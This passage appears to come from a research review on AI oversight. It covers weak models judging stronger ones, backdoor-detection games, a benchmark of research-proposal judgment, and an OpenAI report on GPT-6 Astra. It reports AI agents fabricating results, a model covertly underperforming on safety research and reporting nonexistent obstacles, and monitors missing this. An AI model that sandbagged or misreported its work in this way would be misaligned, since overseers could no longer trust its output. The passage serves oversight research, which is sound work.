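With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the method was on average 16.6% more accurate than various ways of asking the model directly for a verdict. A judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters with over 90% accuracy. The deceptions included fabricating results when the agents ran into obstacles. The method also resists persuasion because the solver uses only facts about the agent's actions and their results, not the agent's explanations.

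This judge had process access, meaning it could read a log of what the agent did. The solver makes no logical mistakes, but it can't detect a requirement that the language model forgot to write down, or correct a wrong answer to one of the small questions. Zhou and colleagues defined the right verdict as the majority verdict of three frontier models that had read the complete log. Work with a fault that most of them missed would therefore have counted as good.

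### What the judge receives

All four methods reduce what the weaker model has to do, but in different ways:

| Study | Help for the weaker model | What it still has to do | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | A strong model's objections | Check the objections | Tests and answer grids |
| Jiang and colleagues | An agreed answer or a narrower dispute | Accept the agreement or settle the dispute | Expert-level benchmarks |
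| Jin and colleagues | None, since it is the critic | Point in a useful direction | Outcome checks and a rubric |
| Zhou and colleagues | A solver that does the logic | Answer small factual questions | Three frontier models |

The critic and the consultants can supply knowledge that the judge lacks, but only if they share it. The solver adds no knowledge, but it can't have a motive to mislead. A weak critic's vague hints are useful only if the strong model knows how to act on them, so the critic helps a producer that is trying to improve its answer but does little against one that is trying to hide something.

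None of the studies established whether the judge knew what the producer knew. A model that gets a logic puzzle wrong may well not know that it is wrong. Catching such mistakes is useful, but informed oversight concerns faults the producer knows about, and a judge could be good at catching the first kind and bad at catching the second.

Backdoor Code comes closest to a real test, because the Houdini has to supply the input that triggers its backdoor. Researchers can therefore confirm that the fault exists and that the Houdini could have exposed it. The Guard never sees that input, and its skill hardly improved with general ability. The game doesn't include a rival with access to the Houdini's reasoning, so it doesn't show how much that access would help a judge.

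The experiments also tested judges on producers that had not trained on those judges' verdicts. A judge that does well against a fixed producer may do worse against one trained on its scores, as happened to the cheap judge in Ye and Benton's experiment. Elasky and colleagues say that better verdicts don't guarantee a better model after training.

### Work without an answer key

Programs and puzzles have answers that researchers can look up, but the only available standard for judging which of two research ideas is better is the opinion of experienced people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on choosing between proposals for AI safety research.

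Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four safety researchers scored the proposals in each group separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% among the revised judgments they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs.

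The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way because there were so few pairs, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best. But it shows that progress on tasks with clear answers need not carry over to this kind of judgment.

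Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those are part of the 92, it matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because models pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one. A producer trained on such a judge would learn to stick closely to the question, even if that didn't improve its research.

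Experts agreed with each other only 77% of the time, even on pairs selected for clear differences, which limits what such a test can measure. When a judge disagrees with the experts, it may be wrong or it may have the better view, and nobody can tell which without doing the research.

### Underperformance that monitors missed

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a producer had done worse work than it could without saying so, and that the judges mostly didn't notice. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and report nonexistent obstacles while it worked on safety research. OpenAI then gave the model identical coding tasks with different descriptions. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research, according to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety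 Research Tasks*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

A judge who saw only one of the two results would have had no reason for suspicion, because 10% could have been the best the model could do. OpenAI found the gap by comparing the two versions, which it could do only because it had built both. Access to the model's reasoning helped less than one might expect. In most of the sessions that first worried staff, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

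IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures that show how much the reasoning revealed. The gap between the two kinds of task was 6 percentage points:

| Attempts left out of the comparison | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

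A monitor looking for a stated plan would therefore have missed most of the effect, while one looking for any sign of doubt would have found nearly all of it but raised many false alarms. In records of ordinary use, the model expressed ethical doubts in 7.9% of its reasoning on safety-related requests, but it explicitly decided to give less help without saying so in only 0.25% of such tasks. Some of the other doubts may also have accompanied weaker work, but the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

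OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to hinder safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training scored quiet underperformance higher than either open refusal or complete work. OpenAI could not determine whether this grader caused the behavior.
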